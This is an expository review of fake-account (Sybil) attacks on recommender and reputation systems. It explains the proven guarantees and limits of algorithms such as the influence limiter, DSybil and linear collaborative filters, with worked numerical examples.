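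An earlier method, based on random walks, ignored more raters than LEGIT+ did on 16 real networks of up to 26,475 accounts. The difference was about 10 percentage points on average and 20 at most. The comparison included no attacks, so the evidence that LEGIT+ resists fakes is the proof, which assumes that attackers don't make new friends among real users. If Mallory gets a real user in another part of the network to accept a friend request from one of her fakes, the fake may qualify for its own share.

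LEGIT+ is also designed to weight everyone it counts as evenly as possible, whether or not they share Alice's taste. Brill and colleagues see a way, in principle, to combine the axiom with similarity of taste, but they expect the simple way of doing so to give poor recommendations.

### Why newcomers have to pay

A service with no social network can judge accounts by their behaviour over time, but someone with a bad record can open a new account. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) describe an online support group for parents of premature babies, where a girl who said she was 15 deceived about 400 members for months. Afterwards the members agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents of premature babies, and the suspicious atmosphere put off some newcomers.

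Friedman and Resnick argue that a community can't avoid this kind of loss if people can change identity freely. In their model, people meet in random pairs. Two people who cooperate each gain 1. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fraction α of the people leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see an account's history but not who owns it.

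If people had to keep their accounts, others could punish a cheat in the next round, and almost everyone would cooperate. With free accounts, the cheat returns as a newcomer. Everyone could agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but a single mistake would then end cooperation for everyone.

A community can sustain cooperation if established members take advantage of newcomers some of the time. Newcomers accept this because they will later be established themselves, and established members don't want to go through it again by starting over under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. The community loses a fraction α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would achieve, where α is the share of members who leave each round. The loss is about 5% when a tenth leave and 11% when a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better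 in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes.

An entry fee would let established members treat newcomers well, but it may shut out the poor. Suppose a member stays for ten rounds on average, expects to gain about 10 in total from cooperating, and could gain an extra 1 per round by cheating. If money matters a hundredth as much to the rich as to the poor, the fee has to be about 100 to deter a rich cheat, and no poor person would pay 100 to gain 10. Friedman and Resnick therefore suggest that an intermediary give each person one certificate per community, without learning which account the person uses it for. This would be the kind of certification Douceur thought necessary.

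Ignoring newcomers' ratings for a fixed period gives no guarantee against fake accounts, because a party with 10,000 accounts can wait out the period on all of them at once. The recommender's designer therefore has to consider how much harm all the accounts could do together.

### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes an algorithm called the influence limiter. It works on top of an ordinary collaborative filter and controls how far each rater can move the predictions for a given target user.

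When Bob rates a film, the recommender records how much his rating changes the prediction for Alice. If Alice later rates the film, Bob earns credit if his rating moved the prediction closer to her opinion and loses credit if it moved the prediction further away. Before Bob's next rating takes effect, the limiter scales it down so that it can do no more harm than his credit so far plus a small allowance, c/n. The total harm Bob does can therefore exceed the total good he does by at most c/n, however he behaves.

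If an attacker has n fake accounts, each with an allowance of c/n, their total harm can exceed their total good by at most c. Resnick and Sami call a recommender (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake accounts can't cause more than c of immediate damage, measured as the increase in prediction error summed over all items. They prove that the influence limiter meets this definition for any n and c, under mild technical assumptions about the attacks.

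As a simplified example, suppose Alice's opinion of each film is either 0 (bad) or 1 (good), and the error is the distance between the prediction and her opinion. Each prediction starts at 0.5, and a rating with full influence moves it by 0.4, to 0.1 or 0.9. If c is 1, the allowance is 0.001 for protection against 1,000 fakes and 0.000001 for protection against a million.

In the system built for 1,000 fakes, an honest rater whose taste matches Alice's can at first move a prediction by only 0.001. Once Alice confirms that the first film was good, the rater has 0.001 of credit on top of the initial 0.001 allowance and can move the next prediction by 0.002. The limit doubles with every correct rating until it no longer matters. A fake rater who wants to promote a bad film might rate five films honestly and then lie about the sixth. The table shows how far each rater can move the prediction.

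| Film | Honest rater, n = 1,000 | Fake rater, n = 1,000 | Honest rater, n = 1,000,000 | Fake rater, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.000016 | 0.000016 |
| 6 (the fake lies) | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.000032 | 0.000032 |
| 7 | 0.064 | 0 | 0.000064 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.000512 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

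When n is 1,000, the fake rater improves the first five predictions by a total of 0.031 and makes the sixth worse by 0.032. The net harm is 0.001, exactly the same as if it had lied about the first film. A longer record lets the rater do more harm with a single lie, but to build that record it must first improve the predictions by more.

Fake accounts also cannot increase their combined credit by correcting one another. If one pushes a prediction the wrong way and a second corrects it, the second gains only as much credit as the first lost. An account that copies an honest rating late gains little credit because the honest rating has already moved the prediction. Resnick and Sami point out that someone who wants as much influence as possible should therefore rate honestly.

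The limit c applies to each target user separately, so the same 1,000 fakes could cause up to 1 unit of damage to each of a million target users. Resnick and Sami allow the target to be a group of people who all receive the same recommendations. Grouping users this way would reduce the number of targets but make the recommendations less personal.

### How much honest information the limiter discards

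A recommender could resist every attack by ignoring all ratings, so robustness is worth little without a measure of how much the recommender still learns from honest people. In the example, the honest rater could have improved each of the first nine predictions by 0.4, or 3.6 in total. When n is 1,000, the actual improvement is 0.51, so the limiter wastes about 3.1. When n is a million, the rater needs 19 films to reach full influence, and the limiter wastes about 7.1. Protecting against a thousand times as many fakes only slightly more than doubles the waste.

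Resnick and Sami proved that this holds generally. The limiter discards O(log(n/c)) information from each honest rater, so the loss grows no faster than in proportion to the logarithm of n/c. They measure information by how much a rating reveals about the target user's opinion, so their result, unlike the example, does not require honest raters to always be right.

Resnick and Sami then proved in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008) that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. In the worst case, the amount of information that any (n, c)-robust recommender must discard from each genuine rater grows at least as fast as log(n/c).

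Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. Suppose 1,000 fake accounts guess whether Alice will like each film. About 500 will be right about the first film, 250 about the first two, and 31 about the first five. After ten films, only about one is likely to have a perfect record. With a million fakes, that would take 20 films. Until then, a good record is weak evidence that a rater knows anything about Alice's taste, and a recommender that trusts informed raters that early will also trust lucky guessers.

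The same reasoning explains why the limit in the example doubles. After k films, about n/2ᵏ of the fakes have a perfect record. If each of them could then do h units of harm, together they could do nh/2ᵏ. The good and bad effects of the fakes' earlier guesses roughly cancel out, so to keep the total harm below c, the recommender must keep h below 2ᵏc/n. This limit starts at c/n and doubles with each correct rating.

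Resnick and Sami conclude that no useful recommender can be robust against an unlimited number of fakes. As n grows without limit, so does log(n/c), and the recommender eventually has to discard everything honest raters contribute. Their result applies to recommenders that meet their definition of robustness. Yu and colleagues' DSybil rests on different assumptions, so the result does not rule out its guarantee.

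The necessary wait grows only logarithmically with the number of fakes, so the theorem is less restrictive for operators than it may seem. In the example, an operator protecting against a billion fakes would have to wait only until the 30th film to give an honest rater full influence. An operator who can't count the fakes can still choose an n far larger than any plausible attack.

The greater difficulty is that the honest rater and Alice must both rate those 30 films. The average MovieLens user has rated about 159 of 87,585 films. If people chose films at random, two such users would have 0.3 films in common on average. Popular films make the real overlap larger, but many honest raters would probably never earn much influence over any one person's recommendations. Learning from several target users at once would help, but Resnick and Sami list how to do this safely as an open question.

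### Damage that the guarantee does not count

The limiter attributes to a rater only the immediate change their rating makes to a prediction. But a collaborative filter also uses each rating to interpret later ones. Suppose fake accounts rate some old films in a pattern that makes the algorithm infer that Bob and Alice have opposite tastes. Alice has already seen those films, so the fakes do her no immediate harm. When Bob later praises a good new film, the algorithm lowers its prediction for Alice, and the limiter attributes the error to Bob.

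Resnick and Sami compare this attack to one in a prediction market, where a trader moves the price to mislead others and then profits from their mistakes. They consider it difficult in a market but a more serious threat in a recommender, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can easily work out how it will respond to a fake rating. The guarantee of at most c units of damage does not cover such attacks. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol for a related problem, in which users repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious user, and an honest user's worst-case loss does not depend on the number of users.

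The limiter also depends on which films Alice chooses to watch. If a fake rater's low rating leads her to skip a good film, she probably won't rate it, and the fake rater keeps its credit. Resnick and Sami leave adjusting for this bias to future work.

Finally, a limit on prediction error does not limit loss, the number of bad recommendations that Alice follows. Suppose the service recommends every film with a prediction above 0.5. A fake account with an allowance of 0.001 can lift a bad film from 0.4995 to 0.5005, which hardly changes the error but puts the film on Alice's list. A thousand fakes could each do this for a different borderline film and cause only 1 unit of damage in total.

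## DSybil, a recommender designed for unlimited fake accounts

DSybil, which Yu and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2009, directly limits loss rather than prediction error. It doesn't check identities or use a social network, and its guarantee covers every attack strategy, including opening new accounts forever. The guarantee requires a limit on how many fake accounts vote for any one item, but that limit can be in the billions.

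DSybil is meant for services like Digg, where people vote for news stories they like, and for file-sharing networks, where they vote for uncorrupted copies of a song. In each round, Alice, a user, picks one item from a set, such as the day's stories, and then reports whether it was good. Every item is either good or bad for her. Other accounts can vote for an item but not against it.

This is a hard learning problem because most accounts don't vote on most items and Alice learns only about the items she tries. Most earlier algorithms with guarantees assumed that everyone votes, or that the quality of every item is eventually revealed. Yu and colleagues knew of only one that needed neither assumption, but it took exponential computing time and its loss grew in proportion to the number of fake accounts.

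### How accounts gain and lose trust

DSybil gives each account a trust score, which can differ from one target user to another. For Alice, it works like this:

1. Every account starts with zero trust.
2. In each round, DSybil adds up the trust of the accounts that voted for each item. An item is "overwhelming" if the total is at least 1.
3. If any items are overwhelming, DSybil recommends one of them, and it doesn't matter which. Otherwise it recommends an item at random.
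4. If the item is bad, DSybil halves the trust of every account that voted for it.
5. If the item is good and was not overwhelming, DSybil divides 0.5 of new trust equally among those of its voters who had none. It then doubles the trust of all the item's voters.
6. If the item is good and was overwhelming, nobody's trust changes.

Suppose DSybil happens to recommend a good story with 50 voters, none of whom has any trust. Each gets 0.01 of trust, which doubles to 0.02. If 50,000 fakes had also voted for it, each account would end up with about 0.00002. The fakes reduce everyone's share without increasing the total.

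The last rule keeps fakes from earning trust too easily. If a good story already has enough trusted voters, Alice doesn't need more votes for it, so DSybil doesn't reward additional votes. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter handles redundant votes by considering their order. Yu and colleagues object that fakes could rush to vote first for a story that would have been popular anyway.

The rule also allows what Yu and colleagues call a choking attack, in which trusted fakes make a good item overwhelming so that honest voters earn no trust from it. The attack can keep honest accounts from gaining trust for a long time, but Alice gets a good item whenever DSybil recommends a choked one.

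This five-round example uses a simpler version of DSybil, designed for a fixed number of fake accounts. Every account starts with a trust of 0.2. A good item that wasn't overwhelming multiplies its voters' trust by 5, and a bad item reduces its voters' trust to zero. E and F are honest accounts, and G and H are fake. Each round has two good items and two bad ones. The table shows each account's trust after each round.

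| Round | Item that Alice gets | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | Random: bad, with a vote from G | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Random: good, with a vote from E | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Random: good, with votes from F and H | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Overwhelming: bad, with a vote from H | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Overwhelming: good, with a vote from a trusted honest account | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

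E doesn't vote in round 3, so no item is overwhelming and DSybil has to choose at random again. H earns trust in that round by voting for a good item, then uses that trust in round 4 to promote a bad one. Alice gets one bad item as a result, but H has no trust left and, in this version, can never earn more.

### Why a few heavy voters are enough

DSybil relies on "guides", Yu and colleagues' term for honest users who share Alice's taste. In the basic analysis, a guide never votes for an item that Alice would find bad, but may ignore many good ones. The dimension, D, is the smallest number of guides whose combined votes cover a given fraction f of the good items. If it takes five guides to cover 60% of the good items, D is 5 for f = 0.6. DSybil doesn't need a list or a count of these guides.

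Yu and colleagues estimated the dimension from their year of votes on 36,103 Digg stories. Even if only 1% of users shared Alice's taste, fewer than five guides could cover 60% of the stories. If every user had cast the average number of votes, about 90, covering 60% would have taken at least 240 guides.

The dimension is small because a small fraction of users vote far more than everyone else. On Digg, the number of users who cast x votes is roughly proportional to x^−1.54, so users with 1,000 votes are only about 35 times rarer than users with 100. The dimension stayed at around 5 when Yu and colleagues removed the 100 heaviest voters, so the result doesn't depend on a few exceptional people. They found similar voting patterns on a programming news site and in film and book ratings. Simulated votes that followed such patterns also gave small dimensions.

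Covering nearly all the good stories would take many more guides, because each new guide mostly votes for stories that others have already covered. DSybil avoids this problem because Alice wants only some good stories each day.

### How many bad items Alice can get

Suppose half the items are good, five guides cover 60% of the good ones, and no item gets more than 1,200 honest votes or 10,000 fake ones. Calculating Alice's loss then takes three steps.

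At worst, a guide first shares the 0.5 of new trust with 11,199 other accounts and gets about 0.000045. The guide's trust then doubles each time DSybil randomly picks a good item that the guide has voted for. Once that trust reaches 1, every item the guide votes for is overwhelming. Yu and colleagues show that each guide needs at most log₂(4 × 11,200) such doublings, rounded up to 16, so the five guides need at most 80.

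A random pick has a 50% chance of being good, and 60% of the good items have a vote from one of the five guides. DSybil therefore finds a useful item in at least 30% of its random picks. It needs about 267 picks on average to find 80 useful items, and half of those picks are bad.

Fakes can also earn trust from the good random picks and use it to make bad items overwhelming. Yu and colleagues calculate that each good pick adds at most 1.5 to the total trust, 1 from doubling existing trust and 0.5 from new trust. The voters for a bad overwhelming item have at least 1 between them and lose half of it, so each such item removes at least 0.5. Each good pick can therefore lead to at most three bad recommendations.

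| | 10,000 fake votes per item | 10 billion fake votes per item |
|---|---|---|
| Useful items needed per guide | 16 | 36 |
| Useful items needed for five guides | 80 | 180 |
| Random picks | 267 | 600 |
| Bad items among the random picks | 133 | 300 |
| Bad overwhelming items | 400 | 900 |
| Total bad items | 533 | 1,200 |

A million times as many fakes only slightly more than doubles the loss. In general, if p is the proportion of items that are good, and W and M are the largest numbers of honest and fake votes on any one item, Alice's expected loss is at most

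D × log₂(4(W + M)) × (1 + 2p)/(pf),

with the logarithm rounded up. When p and f are fixed and fakes outnumber honest voters, this is O(D log M).

The exact numbers are less certain than the rate of growth. The most popular Digg story had 30,720 votes, and using that figure for W would raise the 533 to 600. The published algorithm also immediately doubles any new trust it gives out. Counting this doubling would let a good pick add as much as 2 to the total trust and could raise the bound by a quarter.

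### No recommender can do much better

Yu and colleagues also prove that the worst-case loss of any recommender grows at least in proportion to D log M. Suppose each round has one good item and one bad one. A single guide is hidden among M fakes, and half of the accounts vote for each item. The two items look exactly alike, so any recommender will be wrong half the time. The fakes that voted for the bad item then leave, and the remaining accounts split in half again.

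With 10,000 fakes, the attacker can do this for 13 rounds, giving Alice 6.5 bad items on average. Repeating it with five different guides brings the total to 32.5, or 82.5 with 10 billion fakes. The proof holds even if the guides also vote against every bad item.

DSybil is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant is large. With 10,000 fakes per item, its bound of 533 on Alice's loss is about 16 times the minimum that the proof establishes, so a better algorithm or a tighter analysis might lower the bound considerably.

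### Small changes that ruin the guarantee

Several seemingly sensible changes to DSybil would make the loss grow much faster, such as adding a fixed amount of trust for each success instead of doubling it. If the amount is large, a single good item gives thousands of fakes enough trust to promote bad items. If it is small enough to prevent this, honest guides need a huge number of successes before they have any influence. Yu and colleagues note that the loss would then grow in proportion to M.

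A recommender could also choose the item whose voters have the most total trust, even if that total is tiny. But an attacker could have all its fakes vote for one good item, so that each has at least as much trust as any honest voter. It could then split them into groups of 1,201, each promoting a different bad item. If no good item has more than 1,200 honest voters, every bad item promoted this way would have more total trust than any good item. DSybil resists this attack because it ignores small differences in trust and picks at random until some item reaches the threshold.

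The table shows what 10 billion fakes could do under different rules.

| Rule | Growth of loss with M | Bad items |
|---|---|---|
| DSybil | log M | at most 1,200 |
| Choose at random in proportion to trust | at least √M | about 2,900 |
| Choose the item with the most trust | at least M | about 8.3 million |
| Reward every vote for a good item | at least M | about 10 billion |

In the last case, all the fakes vote for every good item until each has a trust of 1. Any one of them can then make a bad item overwhelming by voting for it.

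### Results on Digg

Yu and colleagues used the Digg votes to estimate how DSybil would perform over a year. They divided the stories into 361 days of 100 stories each, treated them all as good, and added 100 bad stories to each day. Alice read 20 stories a day, and 1% of users shared her taste.

The average real story had 1,239 votes, only 12 of them from guides. Without an attack, 1.3% of the stories DSybil recommended to Alice were bad, because some honest users vote for stories she dislikes. With up to 1,000 fake votes per story, below 6% were bad. With up to 10 billion, about 12% would be bad, or 2.4 a day.

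The 12% is a calculated upper limit. Yu and colleagues did not know what the worst possible attack would be, so they simulated three simpler ones. In one, fake accounts voted for every bad story, which had no effect because accounts that never vote for a good story never gain trust. In the other two, fake accounts voted for good stories before switching to bad ones, and the loss stayed below the calculated limit.

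DSybil does better if Alice has used it before the attack begins. The limit falls from 12% to about 6% after one day of use and about 4% after a month. On a day without an attack, about 1,239 voters share the new trust from an average story, and each voter's trust must double 12 times to reach 1. If 10 billion fakes had also voted, it would have to double 35 times.

The biggest weakness of this evaluation is that the data don't show which users have similar tastes, so Yu and colleagues chose 1% of users at random to be Alice's guides. People who share a taste might all vote for the same stories and leave many others uncovered, which would increase the dimension. The results also depend a good deal on how unusual Alice's taste is. If 10% of users share it, the limit on bad stories falls to 3.8%.

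### A weekly puzzle to limit fake votes

DSybil limits M with a computational puzzle. It uses the puzzle only if some item gets an extraordinary number of votes, such as a billion. From then on, each account must solve a new one-minute puzzle every week, which allows it to vote on as many items as it likes the following week. A network with no central server could base each week's puzzles on the closing prices of well-known shares.

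Voting on each item must also close after a fixed time. If an item is open for a week, voting can fall in at most two calendar weeks, so an attacker who wants to cast 10 billion votes on it must solve at least 5 billion puzzles for one of those weeks. A hijacked computer that is switched on half the time can solve 5,040 puzzles a week, so the attacker needs about a million such computers.

Puzzles normally favour attackers with better hardware, but their advantage matters much less when loss depends on the logarithm of M. If graphics cards let the attacker cast 3,500 times as many votes, the limit in the example would rise from 1,200 bad items to about 1,570. The service would still have to process trillions of votes, and Yu and colleagues don't address attacks that overload its computers.

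### Unlimited over time, limited per item

DSybil tolerates an unlimited number of accounts over time because new accounts have no influence. An account gets its first trust only when Alice likes a randomly chosen item that it voted for. In the example with 10,000 fakes per item, such an item comes up at most about 133 times on average, so DSybil adds at most about 67 units of new trust. These limits hold however many accounts the attacker opens and abandons.

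Without a limit on fake votes for a single item, an attacker could push each guide's share of the new trust arbitrarily close to zero. The guide would then need more and more successes to gain influence, and Alice's loss could grow without limit. The lower bound shows that every recommender in this model has the same problem. DSybil is therefore consistent with Resnick and Sami's conclusion that no useful recommender can withstand unlimited fakes.

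DSybil is also consistent with Douceur's result. The weekly puzzle only limits the number of fake votes according to the attacker's computing power, as Douceur's resource tests do, and DSybil can work even if that limit allows billions of fake votes.

### How realistic the assumptions are

DSybil treats every item as either good or bad. Yu and colleagues say it doesn't suit Netflix or Amazon, where people expect finer distinctions. The guarantee makes no distinction between overwhelming items, so Alice may get an acceptable story when an excellent one was available.

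DSybil also needs a reasonable share of the items to be good. If only 1% are good, the limit in the example with 10,000 fakes rises from 533 bad items to 13,600, because random picks rarely find a good one. The lower bound depends on that share in a similar way, so a better algorithm could not avoid most of this increase. On a site where anyone can submit stories, an attacker could lower the share by submitting many bad ones, so the service would have to limit submissions as well as votes.

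Alice has to give honest feedback, and she has good reason to, because her answers affect only her own recommendations. DSybil could also infer her opinion from how long she spends reading, but then a bad story that held her attention would count as good.

The guides have to agree with Alice nearly all the time. In the example, each time she reads a bad item that one of the five main guides voted for, the limit can rise by about eight bad items, including that one. Fifty such disagreements would do more damage than a thousandfold increase in fake votes. An attacker may also achieve more by bribing one of these guides than by opening another fake account, if nobody else covers the same stories.

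DSybil also needs people to use it for a long time. A limit of 533 bad items doesn't protect someone who reads only 500, and at 20 stories a day, Alice would take almost four weeks to read 533. The loss also depends on how active the guides are. If each guide votes for ten times as many stories, the dimension and the loss fall to about a tenth. Having ten times as many honest users who vote in the same way lowers the example's limit of 1,200 by only about 110.

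Yu and colleagues expect most users to benefit from some time without attacks. If people use DSybil for a year on average and an attack begins at a random moment, 99.7% of them will already have used it for at least a day. But people who join during the attack start without this benefit.

Digg's own history suggests that a new site may be attacked from its first day. Its owners launched an open beta of a rebuilt version on January 14, 2026, and closed it about two months later, according to TechSpot (2026). Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset' because it was flooded with bots* reports that spammers began targeting the beta within hours. Digg banned thousands of accounts and used internal and outside tools, but these measures weren't enough.

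### Later work on DSybil

Yu and colleagues wrote a working version of DSybil and planned to build it into services such as Digg, but there seems to be no public record of any service using it. Follow-up research on DSybil also appears to be scarce, though Yu has continued to work on Sybil attacks, including on a defence for blockchains.

Truong, Kiyavash and Borkar made the most direct criticism in their 2011 paper *Convergence Analysis for an Online Recommendation System*, objecting that DSybil needs a high proportion of good items and ignores negative votes. Their alternative accepts any rating between 0 and 1 and gives more weight to raters who do better than the weighted average. They compared the two algorithms in simulations with 10 raters and 20 items. Both performed equally well when one rater was always right and no items were bad, but DSybil made more mistakes when 10% or 30% of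 the items were bad.

This probably shows that negative votes help in ordinary conditions. Yu and colleagues claim that such votes can never reduce the loss, but they prove only that the votes can't slow its growth in the worst case. However, the comparison provides little evidence about resistance to fake accounts. Truong and colleagues' proof that their algorithm converges on the best rater assumes that each rater's accuracy follows a fixed pattern over time. An attacker who votes honestly to gain trust and then starts lying would break that assumption.

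Another limitation is that Alice must repeatedly receive useful advice from the same guides. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* points this out and offers a guarantee for cases where only a handful of users know anything about each decision, but it allows each fake account to do more damage. *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (Christiano, 2017) goes further, arguing that algorithms for limiting the influence of fake accounts give no meaningful statistical guarantees in the settings it considers. Those settings include honest users pooling what they learn, whereas DSybil makes each user discover separately whom to trust.

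## Guarantees when most ratings are fake

DSybil limits a user's loss by tracking which accounts have given that user good advice. Researchers have also proved guarantees for systems that pool ratings in other ways, and several hold even if honest people supply only a small part of the data. None of the guarantees requires the operator to know in advance which accounts are fake, but each relies on information that the attacker can't supply, such as the target user's own ratings or a manager's spot checks.

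### Letting the target user's ratings decide

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, studied recommenders that estimate how common each combination of tastes is, then use a person's ratings to infer which combination that person probably has. They call such a recommender linear if its estimate from two batches of accounts together is the average of its estimates from each batch alone, weighted by batch size. They prove that this is equivalent to making a separate estimate from each account and averaging them all.

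If 99% of accounts are fake, 99% of that average comes from fakes. Before Alice has rated anything, the recommender is an equal-weight rule, and the attacker controls its predictions. Once she starts rating, the recommender gives more weight to accounts whose data made her ratings likely. Suppose the honest data give each of her ratings a probability of 80% and the fake data give it 40%. Each rating then doubles the weight of the honest data relative to the fake data. The honest share of the weight starts at 1% and rises to 56% after seven ratings, 91% after ten and 99.7% after fifteen. Fakes keep their weight if they predict her ratings as well as honest accounts do, but those predictions don't harm her.

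Yan and Van Roy prove that if a fraction r of the accounts are fake and Alice has rated n films, the average distortion of the predictions for those films is at most

(1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r)).

Distortion here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The bound holds because honest accounts supply a fraction 1 − r of the mixture, so the mixture gives any sequence of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that the honest data alone would give it. With 99% fakes, that probability can fall by a factor of at most 100, so the total distortion is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, however many films Alice rates.

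When the recommender predicts whether Alice will like a film, its share of correct predictions drops by at most the square root of half this bound. About 200 × ln(1/(1 − r)) ratings are therefore enough to keep the drop to five percentage points.

| Fake share of accounts | Ratings Alice must supply |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21 |
| 50% | 139 |
| 90% | 461 |
| 99% | 922 |
| 99.9% | 1,382 |

A recommender that was right 80% of the time without an attack would still be right at least 75% of the time, on average over those films. Each further tenfold increase in the number of accounts per honest account adds about 460 to the number of ratings a user needs for this protection. That number grows slowly, but the average MovieLens user has rated only about 159 films, which is just enough when half the accounts are fake and far too few when 99% are.

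The guarantee holds even if the attackers know the algorithm, all the honest ratings and the order in which Alice will rate films. But it assumes that her ratings follow the patterns in the honest data, so it is less informative about someone whose taste is unlike anyone else's.

### Why nearest neighbours stay misled

Recommenders that rely on the most similar accounts have no such guarantee. Yan and Van Roy show this with an example in which every honest user likes the odd-numbered films and dislikes the even-numbered ones. Here is a version with four films, where 1 means "like" and 0 means "dislike". Each fake copies one honest account's ratings and adds wrong ratings for the films that account hasn't rated.

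| Account | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest B | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Honest C | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Honest D | – | – | – | – |
| Copy of A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy of B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy of D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Alice has correctly rated films 1 and 2, and the recommender is predicting her rating of film 3. Among the accounts that have rated film 3, three agree with her completely: honest A, the copy of A and the copy of B. Two of them like the film and one doesn't, so the prediction is 2/3 instead of 1. Honest B also agrees with Alice but doesn't affect the prediction because B hasn't rated film 3.

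Alice's rating of film 3 exposes the copy of B. But as she rates more films, there are always other fakes that have matched all her ratings so far and are wrong about the next odd-numbered film. Honest accounts with missing ratings drop out of the comparison as quickly as the fakes, so the prediction for every odd-numbered film stays at 2/3 however many films Alice rates. The typical distortion is 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a linear recommender with half its accounts fake, the bound falls below 0.24 after seven ratings and keeps falling.

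Yan and Van Roy accept that someone could design a nearest-neighbour method that handles this example, but it is hard to know whether that method would handle every other attack.

### One film remains exposed

The bound on distortion is an average over all the films Alice rates, so it does not protect any particular film. Suppose that, based on the honest data, she has a 20% chance of liking a certain film. The film's producer opens as many fake accounts as there are honest ones, copies an honest user's ratings into each, and changes only the rating of this film to "like". The fakes predict Alice's other ratings as well as the honest accounts do, so they keep half the weight however many films she rates. Her predicted chance of liking the film rises to 60%. If 99% of the accounts are fake, it rises to 99.2%.

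If Alice watches the film and dislikes it, the fakes lose most of their influence over her later recommendations. But she has already watched it, which is what the producer wanted, and the same accounts can do this to every other user. Requiring newcomers to rate 21 films before they get recommendations, as Yan and Van Roy suggest for the case of 10% fakes, would not prevent this.

The guarantee is an average because an operator doesn't know how many manipulators there are or what they want. That makes sense for an operator who cares about overall accuracy, but the guarantee is weakest against a seller manipulating ratings for one product, which is a common kind of attack.

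### The Netflix experiment

Yan and Van Roy also tested three recommenders on 200,000 Netflix ratings of 500 films by 5,000 users. They used 4,000 of these users as honest accounts and tried to predict the ratings of the other 1,000. They then added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake accounts, so that fakes made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. The fakes gave top ratings to 250 of the films and rated each of the others by drawing at random from that film's real ratings.

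The first recommender used the ten nearest neighbours. The second, kernel density estimation, was linear, with each account contributing an estimate centred on its own ratings. The third, naive Bayes, sorted users into groups with similar tastes. It is only asymptotically linear, meaning it behaves like a linear recommender as the data grow, under assumptions that real ratings may not meet.

Distortion fell for all three methods as users supplied more ratings, up to the experiment's maximum of 40. It stayed below the theoretical bound for the linear recommender and naive Bayes but far exceeded it for the nearest-neighbour method. With 50% fakes and 40 ratings, the bound is about 0.37 of a star. Without an attack, the two robust methods were also more accurate than nearest neighbour for users with long histories, and naive Bayes made the smallest errors. None of the three was competitive with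 Netflix's own system.

These results support the theory but are a weak test of it. Yan and Van Roy tried only one type of attack, which promoted half the catalogue, and measured its average effect. Their data were also unusually dense, since the average user had rated 8% of the films. The linear recommender treats a missing rating as if every rating were equally likely. This reduces the effect of fakes, but in a table as sparse as MovieLens, where the average user has rated 0.18% of the films, it would also obscure most of the information in honest users' ratings.

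### Sharing the cost among honest users

With a linear recommender or DSybil, every user must discover separately which data to trust. The protocol in Paul Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* lets honest users share that work. In the version for collaborative filtering, each round involves one user and one proposed film, and the protocol decides whether the user should watch it. The user then reports a payoff between −ρ and ρ, or gets 0 for skipping the film. Watching a good film counts as a loss if the user would otherwise have watched a great one.

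The protocol keeps a table with a probability for each pair of user and film. Every probability starts at 1. After each report, a learning algorithm adjusts the table to favor pairs that seem to go well together. The probabilities never fall to zero, so the protocol keeps gathering some evidence about every pair. To correct for how rarely it tries a pair, it divides the reported gain by the pair's probability. If Alice had a 20% chance of watching a film and reports a gain of 1, the protocol records a gain of 5.

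Christiano compares the honest users' total payoff with what they would have got by watching only films from the best possible set, chosen with hindsight. The shortfall, or regret, is at most on the order of

ρ × (NT²)^(1/3),

where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of participants, counting both users and films. This holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can use the same protocol. A small group can have films that suit its members better, but it has fewer people to share the cost of learning.

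If k is the average number of rounds per participant, T/N, each extra fake account can increase the honest users' total regret by up to about ρk^(2/3). For k = 1,000 and ρ = 1, that is 100, ignoring constant factors. The bound on regret per honest participant is then about 100 if everyone is honest and 200 if half are. If only a tenth are honest, the bound is 1,000, which is useless because no one could gain more than that in 1,000 rounds. If 1% are honest, participants would need to average more than a million rounds each for the guarantee to be useful.

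A better protocol might reduce this shortfall but could not eliminate it. Christiano proves that honest users must sometimes fall short by at least about ρk^(1/2) for each dishonest user, or 32 in the example. In the proof, each interaction gains or loses 1 with equal probability, so no protocol has a positive expected gain. In hindsight, however, some group will have done well by chance, with a total gain of about √(NT). A protocol designed to match the gain of every possible group must fall short by at least that order of magnitude for one of them.

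At a fixed level of activity, the total harm therefore grows in proportion to the number of fakes. A logarithmic bound like DSybil's is much better when there are many fakes. Christiano's protocol can still help people who rarely get advice from the same accounts twice, because it can connect two people through a long chain of others.

### Authenticated but not distinct

Christiano assumes that users have "verifiable identities", which is a weaker requirement than the certification Douceur said was necessary. According to a footnote, digital signatures or a trusted central party can help to replace the assumption. As in Douceur's model, signatures prevent forgery but don't show that two accounts belong to different people.

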